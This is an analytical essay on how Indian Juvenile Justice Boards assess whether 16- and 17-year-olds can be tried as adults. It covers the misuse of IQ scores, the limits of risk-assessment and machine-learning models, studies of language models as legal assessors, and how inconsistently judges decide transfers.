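*Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* describes an attempt to measure individual maturity. Researchers tested 141 children three times between the ages of 11 and 18 on inhibitory control, risky decisions and the processing of emotion. A statistical model then estimated each child's age from the scores. The index was the difference between the estimated and real age, so a 16-year-old who performed like a typical 15-year-old would count as a year behind. The estimates came within about ten months of the children's real ages, with a correlation of 0.71.

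This is a respectable research result, but it would be a weak basis for a transfer order. An error of ten months in either direction gives a 20-month range, which is most of the two years between a child's 16th and 18th birthdays. The model's estimate of a child's age may also be wrong either because the child is immature or because the tests are imprecise, and nobody can tell from the index alone which reason applies to a particular child.

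### The IQ score in the Chandigarh case

In the Punjab and Haryana High Court's *ABC (Minor) v. State of Union Territory Chandigarh* (2024), a defence lawyer tried to infer a boy's maturity from his IQ score. The boy was 16 years and four months old on 5 January 2024, when, according to the complaint, he sexually assaulted a neighbour's son. On 7 March the psychiatry department of a government hospital examined him and reported an IQ of 86, which it called "dull average". The Board still found that he had the mental capacity to commit the offence, and transferred his case on 30 March. The Children's Court dismissed his appeal in June.

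Before the High Court, his counsel relied on this formula:

IQ = (mental age ÷ biological age) × 100

Mental age is the age at which an average child performs as well as the child in question. The hospital tested the boy when he was 16 and a half, so his IQ of 86 gives a mental age of about 14 years and two months (0.86 × 16.5). Counsel argued that he therefore had the mental capacity of a child below 15. This argument is attractive because the Act does not allow anyone under 16 to be tried as an adult, but that limit refers to calendar age, and the arithmetic is also unsound.

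Psychologists used this formula in the early twentieth century, but most modern tests do not. A modern test compares people with others of their own age, and scores at every age have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 86 means that the boy did better than about 18 per cent of people his age, and multiplying it by his age does not produce a mental age. One problem with the old formula is that performance on such tests levels off in the mid-teens. The formula would give a 40-year-old with an IQ of 86 a mental age of 34, which means very little, because 34-year-olds and 40-year-olds perform about equally well.

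Some older tests still used in India, such as the Binet-Kamat, report a mental age. The judgment does not name the hospital's test, so counsel's formula may have been right for that test. Even if it was, the levelling-off would make a mental age hard to interpret for a boy of 16 and a half.

Modern scoring creates a more serious difficulty for using IQ under Section 15. It is designed to remove the effect of age by comparing people only with their own age group, so an average ten-year-old and an average 30-year-old both score 100. Even a perfectly accurate IQ score therefore could not show whether a 16-year-old was as mature as an adult.

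No IQ score is perfectly accurate, either. Psychologists express the consistency of a test as its reliability, a number between 0 and 1, and calculate the typical error in one person's score from it:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

With a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.90, the standard error is 15 × √0.10, or about 4.7 points. A 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so for an IQ of 86 it is roughly 77 to 95, or "borderline" to "average" on the usual labels. By counsel's formula, the boy's mental age could have been anything from about 12 years and eight months to 15 years and eight months. The top of the IQ range, 95, is the score that the Board in the Gurugram case had used as evidence against a child. A better test, with a reliability of 0.95, would still leave a range of 79 to 93.

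Justice Kuldeep Tiwari accepted the formula's result without discussing the formula itself. He wrote that "as per medical jurisprudence" a child with an IQ of 85 to 90 falls in the age group of 14 to 15, and that the Board's finding on mental capacity therefore needed reconsideration. Taken as a general rule, the claim about IQ is wrong even by counsel's formula, which would give a ten-year-old with an IQ of 86 a mental age below nine. Tiwari then quoted the Supreme Court's warning that a child's intelligence does not establish emotional competence.

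Counsel said the Children's Court had done no better. It had reasoned that the boy could not be below average because he had chosen a science course at school, but he had chosen humanities.

Tiwari set aside both orders and sent the case back to the Board for a fresh assessment. He had better grounds for this than the IQ score. He found that the Board had ignored the probation officer's report, which said that the boy did not know the consequences of the act and described a neglected child whose mother lived in her native village and whose father paid him little attention. The Board had also given the defence only five minutes to read the reports. Tiwari's order leaves the boy's capacity undecided, but he also wrote that the Board should have kept the case, which is hard to reconcile with asking it to decide afresh.

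A Board in Gurugram read too much into an IQ score to a child's disadvantage, and a High Court in Chandigarh did so in a child's favour. Scoring software could have printed the 95 per cent range beside the score of 86 and noted that the score compares the boy only with others of his age, but it could not have made the score a measure of maturity.

### Testing a child months later

The hospital examined the boy in Chandigarh two months after the alleged offence. The doctors noted that he was cooperative, understood the questions and gave relevant answers, but that he looked sad and wept during the interview. Distress can lower a test score by making it hard to concentrate, but it is impossible to say whether it lowered his.

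Other influences can make a child seem more capable than he was at the time of the offence. NCPCR counts knowledge of the law and its punishments as part of understanding the consequences of an offence. By March, after an arrest, meetings with lawyers and appearances before the Board, almost any boy would know that such an accusation can lead to years in custody. A psychologist who asked him about it then could easily mistake what he had learned since his arrest for what he knew in January. A relative might also distort the result in either direction by coaching a child to act confused or to sound as responsible as possible.

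This problem gets worse as the delay grows. In the Gurugram case, the boy was about to turn 21 when his counsel asked the Supreme Court of India in January 2022 to take up the appeals. If psychosocial maturity rises as steadily as Icenogle and colleagues' results for India suggest, a test at 21 would overstate most people's self-control at 16. A psychologist could subtract the average growth between those ages, but that would again apply a group average to one person.

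Delay affects some evidence less. School reports and medical records from before the offence do not depend on the child's mood during the interview. A person's IQ relative to others of the same age also tends to be fairly stable over a few months, so a late test can still reveal a long-standing intellectual disability.

Courts also ask psychiatrists to reconstruct past states of mind when an accused person pleads insanity, and this is generally accepted as possible. But in those cases the psychiatrist is usually looking for a serious disorder, often one with a documented history. Ordinary differences in maturity between 16-year-olds leave much less evidence, and a boy's ability to stop himself on a particular evening, with particular friends around him, may leave none.

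### Is capacity to commit an offence a clinical question?

The clinicians at NIMHANS look for impairments of a child's social judgement because they think a yes-or-no answer to the statutory question "is of little use" in decisions about a child. In guidance notes reproduced in LawWeb's *What are important factors to be considered by JJB or children court* (2024), they write that the answer is nearly always yes, and that being capable of an offence does not mean that a person has committed it or will.

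IQ tests have only a small place in their procedure. If a child cannot answer most questions, or answers like a much younger child, the assessor may suspect an intellectual disability, and a psychologist at a mental health facility should then confirm it with a test. Used in this way, the Chandigarh score would have suggested that the boy had no intellectual disability, and not much more. (The usual cut-off is about 70, well below the range of 77 to 95.)

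However, NIMHANS has changed the question as well as the method. A child may have suffered abuse and used drugs and still have sound judgement, and the form does not specify how many ticks amount to a lack of capacity. Pardiwala's definition of mental capacity in the Bihar case brought the law closer to the clinicians' approach. But the Board still has to reach a conclusion from a list of impairments, and neither the form nor the Act explains how.

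Some experts give the bare answer that NIMHANS warns against. In a case from Chhattisgarh, the police accused a boy of 17 years and seven months of murdering his parents together with six others. A psychiatrist, a social worker and a counsellor reported that he was able to commit the offence and understand its consequences. The High Court described their report as two lines long. They did not say how they had assessed him or which factors they had considered. The Board relied on their report and transferred him. In May 2024 Justice Parth Prateem Sahu held that the Board had failed in its duty under Section 15, as LawWeb records.

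Fisher, Faigman and Appelbaum argue in *Toward a Jurisprudence of Psychiatric Evidence* that general psychiatric findings and their application to one person raise fundamentally different scientific and professional considerations, even though the same rules of evidence govern both. The Chhattisgarh report contained only a conclusion about one boy, without supporting research or observations that a judge could check.

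A Board must still decide despite these weaknesses, because Parliament has given it the question. Courts regularly decide things that nobody can measure, such as what a person intended. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience likewise argues that if no expert can offer a sound opinion about one defendant's maturity, family, friends, police officers and victims can still give evidence of it. In India much of this evidence reaches the Board through the social investigation report. It may be no more accurate than a test, since a neighbour who has heard about the charge may remember the child differently, but the Board can at least understand and question it.

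Much then depends on how the Board treats the remaining doubt. In *Miller*, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that suitable occasions to sentence a juvenile to life without parole would be "uncommon", and the MacArthur brief suggests that she saw the research on average maturity as creating something like a presumption against that sentence. An Indian Board could reason the same way. Under section 18(3) it "may" transfer a child, so it is free to keep the case if it cannot tell whether a 17-year-old had an adult's self-control. Supporters of the 2015 Act could object that such doubt exists in almost every case, and that Parliament plainly meant some children to be tried as adults. The Act does not settle the disagreement, because it sets no standard of proof for the assessment.

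## What would an algorithm trained on past cases predict?

In machine learning, software derives its own rules from past cases by finding which features of a case tend to go with which result. It can combine dozens of facts at once, so it may seem well suited to the preliminary assessment, where neither the Act nor the clinicians explain how to combine the evidence.

Suppose that a state government wanted such a model for Section 15. Its developer would go through four steps.

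1. Choose the inputs. These might be the child's age in months, years of schooling, IQ, drug use, earlier cases and the present charge, taken from a few thousand old files.
2. Choose the outcome, which is the fact about each past child that the model will learn to predict.
3. Fit the model. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the program gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs to get a total *s*, and converts it into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s). It adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible.
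4. Test the model on cases that it did not see during fitting.

The main difficulty is choosing an outcome for the model to predict. A program that reads X-rays can learn from biopsies, and a bank's model can learn from whether borrowers repaid their loans. No later event shows what a 16-year-old could understand or resist on the evening of an alleged offence. A trial does not show it either, because the trial decides whether he committed the act. The developer must therefore use a substitute from the files: the Board's order, an expert's opinion, or a record of later offending. The model will predict that substitute, whatever the developer calls the score.

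### Past Board orders

A model that learns from Board orders predicts what a Board would do. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) illustrates this with French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Like Section 15, the French Civil Code lists matters to consider without giving them weights. Its list for judges includes the child's wishes and expert reports.

Zambrano collected 18,937 rulings from 2007 to 2017. He used a language model to extract the facts from each judgment, then trained models to predict whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both in turn. Some models learned from a single judge's rulings, and a general model learned from those of many judges. He scored them by F1, a measure that combines how many of a model's predictions are right with how many of the actual outcomes it finds. The best single-judge models reached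 92.85 per cent, against 82.63 per cent for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times as many examples. Models trained on one judge's rulings did not predict another judge's rulings well.

The gap probably overstates the judge's influence. The higher figure comes from the best of the single-judge models, and a judge at one court hears families from one region, whose circumstances may be alike. The facts used as inputs also came from the judgments, and a judge who has decided for the mother will tend to record the facts that favour her, which makes the decision easier to predict. A model trained on Indian Board orders would have the same advantage in testing but would lose it in real use, when the Board has not yet written its order.

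Still, the French results suggest that much of what a model learns from past decisions is the decision-makers' habits. If many Boards treat an average IQ as proof of mental capacity, as the one in Gurugram did, a model trained on their orders will give IQ a large weight, and it will look accurate in testing because the test cases contain the same mistake.

Fitting a model to thousands of orders from many Boards would reduce the effect of any one Board's errors, such as transferring a child because its members were tired or in a hurry. But the model would still reproduce errors that most Boards share. Using only orders that survived an appeal would not solve this, because appealed cases are few and unusual, and a higher court that upholds an order may have checked only that the Board followed the law.

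### Expert opinions

Expert opinions seem a better choice, since a psychologist has at least examined the child. For *Large language model approach to uncover reasoning patterns in forensic psychiatric assessment*, Lieslehto, Tiihonen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 253 reports from Finland's largest forensic hospital. Examiners there decide whether an accused person was criminally responsible, meaning able to understand the act and control their behaviour at the time. They had found 120 people responsible, 107 not responsible and 26 in between.

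The researchers divided each report into nine sections and used a small language model to turn each section into a list of 768 numbers. They then trained a second program to distinguish people who were responsible from those who were not. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who was not responsible than to a randomly chosen person who was. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

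The AUC was 0.99 for the examiners' conclusions, which is unsurprising because that section contains the answer. It was 0.90 for the psychiatric assessment, 0.88 for the psychological assessment and 0.56 for the legal documents, which include the description of the crime. It was 0.94 for all the sections combined, excluding the conclusions.

These figures are high, but they measure agreement with the hospital's own examiners. Lieslehto and colleagues had no independent record of who was responsible, and they say they were studying how examiners reason, not building a clinical tool. An Indian developer would also have a harder task, because ordinary immaturity at 16 has no sign comparable to those of schizophrenia spectrum disorders. Nearly four-fifths of the people found not responsible in the study had such a disorder, against almost none of those found responsible, so words such as "voice"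 and "auditory hallucination" separated the groups well.

A model trained on the Finnish psychiatric assessments could do badly in India because it would treat impulsiveness in the opposite way from Indian law. In the Finnish assessments, the word "impulsive" was associated with a finding of full responsibility, probably because it described adults with personality disorders, which seldom excuse a crime. In the Gurugram judgment, Nath treated undeveloped impulse control as a reason to doubt a teenager's capacity.

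An Indian developer would also have worse expert opinions to train a model on. A Finnish examination usually lasts about two months, mostly in hospital, and involves psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses and social workers, while the experts in the Chhattisgarh case wrote two lines. A model trained on reports like theirs could learn only that experts nearly always answer yes.

### Later offending

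Reoffending is the only substitute that does not depend on someone's opinion of the child's mind, and most existing risk scores are built to predict it. The most relevant evidence comes from Catalonia, Spain. *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019) used records of 4,753 young people who finished a juvenile sentence there in 2010 for offences committed between the ages of 12 and 17. It counted them as reoffending if they were rearrested by the end of 2015.

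For 855 of them, professionals had filled in the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY) towards the end of the sentence. The professional rates 24 risk factors, such as a history of violence or drug problems, as low, moderate or high, and marks six protective factors as present or absent. The risk ratings are added up, and the professional then gives an overall rating, taking the total into account without being bound by it.

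The researchers compared SAVRY with seven machine-learning methods on these 855 people. They split the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, rotating until each part had been tested, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. The machine-learning figures below are for logistic regression, which did as well as any other method, including a small neural network.

| What made the prediction | AUC |
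|---|---|
| SAVRY total | 0.64 |
| Professional's overall rating | 0.66 |
| Machine learning on SAVRY ratings | 0.66 |
| Machine learning on demographics and criminal history | 0.70 |
| Machine learning on both | 0.71 |

Given one young person who reoffended and one who did not, the best model ranks the one who reoffended as higher risk about 71 times in 100, a modest gain over the professional's 66. Miron, Tolan and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise on the same data in *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism*, and their best result was about 73 times in 100.

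The gain came with more unequal errors. Among young people who did not reoffend, the models labelled foreigners high risk at almost twice the rate of Spaniards. The gap was much smaller for SAVRY's total score, although it too was harsher on young people of North African origin. In the later study, logistic regression on demographics and criminal history wrongly labelled boys high risk at three or four times the rate for girls.

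The differences arise largely because recorded reoffending rates differed between groups: 46 per cent for foreigners and 32 per cent for Spaniards, and 40 per cent for males and 20 per cent for females. A model that learns this raises the score of every foreigner, including those who will never offend again, so more of them cross the threshold for "high risk". The recorded rates may be wrong, since police who watch one group more closely will arrest more of its members. Removing nationality from the inputs does not solve the problem, because other inputs, such as the province where someone lives, can partly reveal nationality.

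Before training, Miron and colleagues either resampled the data so that the groups had equal rates of reoffending or re-encoded it to hide group membership. Both methods narrowed the gaps in many tests but lowered AUC by an average of about 0.01 and 0.06 respectively. Neither ensured equal treatment, and in some tests girls were disadvantaged instead. Mathematicians have proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once.

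*Accuracy and Fairness for Juvenile Justice Risk Assessments* partly defends such models, arguing that complaints of bias often confuse the algorithm with its training data or with how officials use its output. This distinction is useful and could support a case for better data, but knowing that the arrest records were at fault does not help a boy who has been given a wrong score.

Checking for unequal treatment takes a lot of data. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) returned to the Catalan records, which had 4,652 usable cases, and examined 41 groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age and origin. The estimates for small groups were so uncertain that it was nearly impossible to make reliable claims of fairness or unfairness. An Indian developer would want to compare children by religion, caste, tribe and state, and would soon have too few cases in some groups.

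Miron and colleagues also examined which inputs mattered most in two models. When all the inputs were available, the ten most important in each model were fixed traits or personal history, including sex, nationality, age, province and criminal record. A young person could not change most of them. In 2020 the researchers knew of no machine-learning system of this kind in use in juvenile justice.

Even a much better model of this kind would suit Section 15 poorly. The Catalan children had completed their sentences, whereas a child before the Board has not yet been tried. Reoffending also depends on how the justice system treats a child. A boy who spends ten years in custody has few chances to be rearrested, and one who leaves a special home after good schooling may have changed. Reoffending data therefore partly reflect earlier transfer decisions.

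### Risk is not capacity

A risk score estimates what a child may do later, while Section 15 concerns what he was capable of at the time of the alleged offence. A child can have a high risk score and low capacity, or the reverse.

Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), writing about American sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, argue that young people's impulsiveness and the influence of their friends make them both more likely to reoffend and less to blame for what they have done. A judge who knows that a defendant is young can weigh both effects. But if the judge sees only the words "high risk", which also suggest that the defendant has a bad character, his youth may count against him twice without the judge realising it.

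They tested how much youth matters in COMPAS, a commercial risk tool whose formula is secret. Using 4,020 cases from Broward County in Florida, they measured how much of the variation in its score for violent reoffending each known factor explained. Age alone explained 57 per cent. All the criminal history they had, including the current charge, explained about 20 per cent, and sex and race together explained about 10 per cent. After they accounted for all the other factors in their data, age still explained 48 per cent. Some of this may come from things that vary with age but were missing from their data, such as having a job.

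These percentages show what influences the score, not that it is inaccurate, since younger people do commit more violent crime. Stevenson and Slobogin compare two defendants. James is 18, is charged with possessing marijuana, has a similar charge pending and once missed a court date. Carl is 40, is charged with aggravated assault and has a conviction for armed robbery. The two could well receive the same score, James mostly because of his age and Carl mostly because of what he has done.

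The tools in that study are for adults, and all the defendants in its data were at least 18. In Section 15 cases every child was 16 or 17 at the time of the alleged offence, so age could not vary much. The conflict would come from other inputs. Drug problems and violence at home raise a child's risk score on SAVRY, while the NIMHANS form treats drug use and abuse as reasons to doubt a child's capacity. A boy who grew up with a violent father and started using drugs at 13 would look more dangerous on SAVRY and less capable on the NIMHANS form. If a Board took his high risk score as a reason for transfer, it would be using his impairments against him.

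Future danger is not among the four parameters. A supporter of adult trials could answer that public safety matters too, and a serious danger to others might seem a good reason for an adult trial. The Gujarat High Court's list of relevant factors gives this view some support. If Parliament wants Boards to consider future danger, it could add a fifth parameter. Lawyers could then argue about a risk score as evidence of risk, which would be more honest than treating it as a measure of maturity.

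Catalan law requires a risk assessment before a prisoner's final release. Even so, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which examines the Catalan prison tool RisCanvi, says that officials must use the tool only within its intended scope.

### How often would a good test be wrong?

Suppose someone nevertheless developed a test for lack of capacity with a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning that it flags 80 per cent of children who lack capacity, and a specificity of 80 per cent, meaning that it leaves unflagged 80 per cent of children who have capacity. Suppose also that 20 per cent of the children who come before the Boards lack capacity. The results for 1,000 children would be as follows.

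| | Lack capacity | Have capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 640 | 680 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The test is right about 800 children in 1,000, but it is wrong about half of those it flags. This happens because children with capacity are four times as numerous, so a small error rate among them produces as many flags as a high success rate among the others. In general:

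share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the share of children who lack capacity. If *p* were 50 per cent, about 80 per cent of the children the same test flagged would lack capacity, but only about 17 per cent would if *p* were 5 per cent. A Board therefore can't tell how likely a flagged child is to lack capacity without knowing *p*, and nobody knows *p* for India.

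Most people would worry more about the 40 children whose lack of capacity the test misses, since they might face an adult trial. The developer could lower the threshold to catch more of them, but the test would then also flag more children who have capacity. Deciding how many mistakes of one kind to accept to avoid one of the other requires a judgement about justice that cannot be derived from the data.

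These calculations also assume that someone knows which children truly lack capacity. Without a record of the truth, a developer could not measure the 80 per cent figures and could only compare the test with expert opinion, which can be badly misleading. If experts were right 80 per cent of the time about each group, they would say that 320 children lack capacity, the same number as in the first row of the table. A perfect test would identify only 160 of those children, so its sensitivity would appear to be 50 per cent, while a test that copied all the experts' mistakes would appear perfect.

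### Language models as assessors

A large language model avoids some of these problems. Older scores need a short list of facts in fixed categories, while a language model can read a social investigation report as the probation officer wrote it, or an interview transcript, and answer questions about it. It also needs no past Section 15 cases. A Board could give it the child's file, the four parameters and the NIMHANS notes, and ask for an assessment.

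*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges by giving it an experiment the judges had already taken. The experiment used an invented appeal in a war crimes case, with four versions that varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, while sympathy for the defendant did not.

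GPT-4o decided much as law students had. Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, quotes the study's conclusion that GPT-4o was therefore a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than they are. The invented appeal has no correct answer, so this reasoning takes the professionals as the standard. For a Board, indifference to sympathy could be good or bad. Members should not keep a boy's case because he is charming, but they must consider his circumstances, and an assessor that treated neglect or abuse as irrelevant would misapply the Act.

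A larger study, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (September 2026), compared how 26 models and human participants answered 25 questions about whether conduct was legally reasonable. The models' answers generally followed the human ones but varied less. The models also sometimes turned a flexible standard into a fixed rule, and tended to favour the government and corporations more than people did. The experiment did not concern children or criminal trials, but a tendency to side with the government would matter in a proceeding that the state brings against a child. Uniform answers would make Boards more consistent, but if every Board used the same model, they would all repeat its mistakes.

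In another experiment, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige swayed the models less than it sways people (the halo effect), but that the models showed more of the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. Their answers also varied from one run to the next, and some models occasionally refused to answer. Many Section 15 files describe a victim who has suffered terribly. That suffering should not affect a judgement of what the accused child was able to understand, but it might affect these models' judgements.

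Older models could also produce convincing nonsense. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), examiners marked models that sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and one remarked of the output that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The most advanced model tested was GPT-4.1, and models have improved a good deal since, so this is weak evidence about current models.

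The results on psychological judgement are more favourable. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) gave models and mental health professionals patients' first-person accounts of their lives and asked both to diagnose personality disorders. The models scored higher on diagnosis but were also prone to bias and overconfidence. The professionals, who would normally see and question the patient, had only the text, and they often disagreed with one another. The study used few accounts because reading more would have exhausted the human participants. It suggests that a language model can infer a lot from a written account, perhaps more than a professional can under the same conditions.

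Better models could overcome several objections to an algorithmic assessor. Current models can already use details that a points table leaves out, and better ones will probably make fewer legal errors and give more consistent answers. A developer could test some of this without knowing any child's true capacity. For example, they could change the child's religion in a file to see whether the assessment changes, run the same file ten times and compare the answers, or check that every fact in the answer appears in the documents.

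Other objections would remain even if models became much more intelligent. A model that reads a file depends on what the probation officer noticed and wrote down. The boy in Chandigarh wept during his interview, and a transcript might leave that out. A model that questioned the child directly would still do so weeks or months after the event, with all the weaknesses of late testing.

The problem of the missing outcome also remains. Psychiatry has no blood test or scan that could settle a disagreement between a model and a clinician. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* notes that the clinical interview has been the cornerstone of practice because such biological markers are lacking. Even if a future model judged adolescents' maturity better than any psychologist, a test against psychologists' opinions would count every disagreement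 as the model's error.

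## Are human assessments consistent enough to be preferred?

Nobody can show that the Boards judge children's capacity correctly, or that an algorithm would. Supporters of automation can therefore ask, in fairness, that an algorithm be compared with India's actual Boards rather than with an ideal Board that reads every page and understands adolescents.

### The case for a formula

People who read the same file often reach different conclusions, so whether a boy faces an adult trial depends partly on who sits on his Board. Assessors may also be swayed by facts that have no bearing on his capacity, such as how badly the victim was hurt. They have little chance to improve, because they seldom find out when they were wrong. A magistrate who transfers a boy may never hear of him again. A formula gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same. Anyone can inspect a simple formula, and a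 correction to it applies everywhere it is used.

Decades of psychological research support this view. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts predict better by using their own judgement or a formula. In 1996 he and William Grove reviewed more than a hundred comparisons from medicine, psychology and other fields. The formula usually did at least as well as the experts, who were clearly more accurate in only a few comparisons. Later reviews found broadly similar results, though the formula's average advantage was modest. One likely reason is that a formula weighs each fact in the same way every time, which people find hard to do.

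The best-known legal example concerns bail in New York City, where judges had to predict whether a defendant would return to court. In a study published in 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on past cases and found that judges had released many people it rated as very risky while jailing others it rated as safe. They estimated that following the model, which no court had tried, could have reduced either missed court dates or the number of people jailed without increasing the other. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied partly on comparisons between lenient and strict judges who handled similar cases.

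In the more recent Catalan research on young offenders, machine learning did only slightly better than the professionals, and adding up the professionals' ratings of each risk factor did slightly worse. A formula is therefore not always better than the professionals whose ratings it uses.

### What 742 judges did with the same cases

The most direct Indian evidence of disagreement comes from *Factors Impacting Judicial Decision-Making on Juvenile Transfer in India* (2023) by SAMVAD, a government-funded child protection and mental health initiative at NIMHANS. SAMVAD sent six invented cases to judges whose posts involve transfer decisions. The 742 who replied, about 54 per cent of those eligible, came from 20 states and three union territories. Of these judges, 345 were magistrates on Boards, and the others sat in Children's Courts, Sessions Courts or special courts for sexual offences against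 children.

The accused was a boy in every case. Four cases involved physical or sexual violence that ended in serious injury or death. The other two involved a consenting relationship between adolescents, which Indian law treats as child sexual abuse because nobody under 18 can legally consent. One led to a pregnancy.

| Case | Judges favouring transfer | Chance that two judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
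| Physical violence, serious injury | 38% | 47% |
| Physical violence, death | 54% | 50% |
| Sexual violence, serious injury | 68% | 44% |
| Sexual violence, death | 64% | 46% |
| Consenting relationship | 28% | 40% |
| Consenting relationship, pregnancy | 42% | 49% |

The last column follows from the one before it. If a share *p* of judges favours transfer, the chance that two judges picked at random disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This chance cannot exceed 50 per cent, the rate at which two tossed coins differ, and it was fairly close to 50 per cent in all six cases.

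Majority voting among a Board's three members should reduce disagreement when most people lean the same way, but it does very little when they are evenly split. If social workers are as likely to favour transfer as judges, and each member votes independently, the chance of a majority for transfer is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that one member favours it. For the consenting relationship without a pregnancy, this is 19 per cent, and the chance of disagreement falls from 40 per cent between two individuals to 31 per cent between two Boards. For the physical violence that ended in death, the chance of a transfer is 56 per cent, and two Boards would still disagree 49 per cent of the time.

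Real Boards might agree more than this. Their members talk to each other, meet the child and receive an expert's report, while the judges in the study answered an online form about a short hypothetical case. SAMVAD also did not survey the Boards' social workers, whose training might lead them to vote differently. But decisions in real cases might also vary more, because the evidence depends on who interviewed the child and wrote the reports, while all 742 judges had the same facts.

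The study also suggests that irrelevant facts influenced the judges. They agreed or disagreed with statements about each boy, and SAMVAD scored their answers as "child-oriented" or not. On mental capacity, 55 per cent gave child-oriented answers about the boy in the consenting relationship, but only 36 per cent did so when the girl became pregnant. A boy may have failed to foresee a pregnancy, but the pregnancy cannot have made his mind more mature at the time. If the two stories also differed in other ways, such as the boys' family circumstances, that could explain part of the gap.

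The judges also seem to have given great weight to criminal intent, which is not one of the four parameters. After allowing for the judges' other answers, SAMVAD found that those who readily saw criminal intent were about four times as likely to favour transfer in the relationship cases, more than three times as likely in cases of physical violence, and more than twice as likely in cases of sexual violence. Answers on mental capacity, which is one of the parameters, changed the likelihood by a factor of only about one and a half. In each of the six cases, at least 70 per cent of the judges acknowledged that the boy's circumstances had contributed to what he did, but their views on this made a significant difference to transfer in only two. Many of these judges seem to have approached the cases much as a criminal court would, although Justice Nagarathna warned in October 2026, according to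 Hindustan Times, that a Board "is not intended to be a miniature criminal court".

One weakness of the study is that its idea of a child-oriented answer is partly a matter of opinion. To score well on mental capacity, a judge had to accept that adolescents lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions. But Icenogle and colleagues found that most 16-year-olds reason about as well as adults when calm, and Section 15 is based on the assumption that some have enough capacity for an adult trial. A judge who scored poorly may simply have been applying the Act. The figures in the table don't depend on this scoring, so they are stronger evidence.

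### How the Boards work in practice

Many Boards are short of members and behind with their work. Hindustan Times reports figures that Nagarathna cited from the India Justice Report. Of the 470 Boards that responded, 111 (nearly a quarter) did not have all their members, and 55 per cent of cases before the Boards were pending as of October 2023. These figures cover all the Boards' work, not only preliminary assessments.

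If only the magistrate and one social worker are present, for example because of a vacancy, the magistrate's opinion always decides a vote on transfer, because the Act lets it prevail when there is no majority. SAMVAD cites anecdotal accounts that magistrates generally get their way even on full Boards. There are exceptions, such as the Bihar case, where a majority of the Board overruled the magistrate.

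Boards also have no single method for the assessment. National Law University Odisha's *Practice of Preliminary Assessment* (2019) noted that Boards had no guidelines for determining a child's mental capacity, and reported the criticism that the result would be the Board's entirely subjective opinion. SAMVAD writes that the Supreme Court solved this in the 2022 Gurugram judgment by directing everyone to use the NIMHANS method. NCPCR describes a weaker direction, for the central government and the child rights commissions to consider issuing guidelines. NCPCR's account seems closer to what happened, since NCPCR then drafted its own guidelines. It said that they would make the assessments uniform, but the final version left the choice of tests to the experts.

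The Allahabad High Court, whose rulings bind the courts of Uttar Pradesh, went further in 2025. According to Singh, it told Boards and Children's Courts to obtain an intelligence test and make clear findings on whether the child could understand the consequences. He doubts that many districts can comply, because the tests take time and need proper kits, and there are few trained psychologists. Some tests assume formal schooling, while others, such as Bhatia's Battery, suit children with little schooling. A child's result may therefore depend on which test the local psychologist has. Requiring an intelligence test would make the procedure more uniform, but it would also encourage Boards to read too much into an IQ score.

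The High Courts themselves emphasise different facts. In a murder case that the Madhya Pradesh High Court decided in July 2024, the judge treated a boy's Facebook posts as relevant because they showed him taking pride in the offence and in dominating others. He also relied on an earlier criminal case against the boy, and said that ignoring such cases would be misplaced sympathy. Singh found almost no discussion of a psychological report or the boy's IQ in that ruling, whereas the judge in the Chandigarh case gave weight to an IQ of 86. A lawyer reading both rulings would find it hard to know what evidence to prepare, although the facts of the cases differed and the two courts might have agreed about the same boy.

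Singh describes another ruling that shows how little an expert's report may contribute. In 2023 a psychologist in Chhattisgarh reported that a boy accused of sexual offences had not known that his act was a crime. The Board transferred him anyway, and the High Court upheld the transfer because the psychologist had given no strong reasons and her opinion did not match the facts. The following year the same court rejected a transfer that rested on a two-line report that another boy was capable. The court was consistent in demanding reasons, which the experts had failed to give in both cases.

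When experts differ, court orders can easily differ too. O'Donnell and Lurigio (2008), in *Psychosocial Predictors of Clinicians Recommendations and Judges Placement Orders*, examined the cases of 248 young people aged 11 to 17 in Chicago's juvenile court and found that judges tended to adopt clinicians' recommendations on where to place them. Those judges were sentencing young people, not deciding whether to try them as adults. Indian judges may be more sceptical. Of those who answered SAMVAD, 62 per cent considered the assessment a fundamentally judicial exercise, although 95 per cent thought it advisable to have help from mental health professionals.

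With better records, the Boards would know more about the results of their decisions. In October 2026 Chief Justice Surya Kant called for regular, independent evaluation of how many young people return to school, find work and never come before a Board again, Hindustan Times reports. Such evaluation would help in judging rehabilitation, but it would not show whether a Board had been right about a child's capacity.

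### Would a formula be an improvement?

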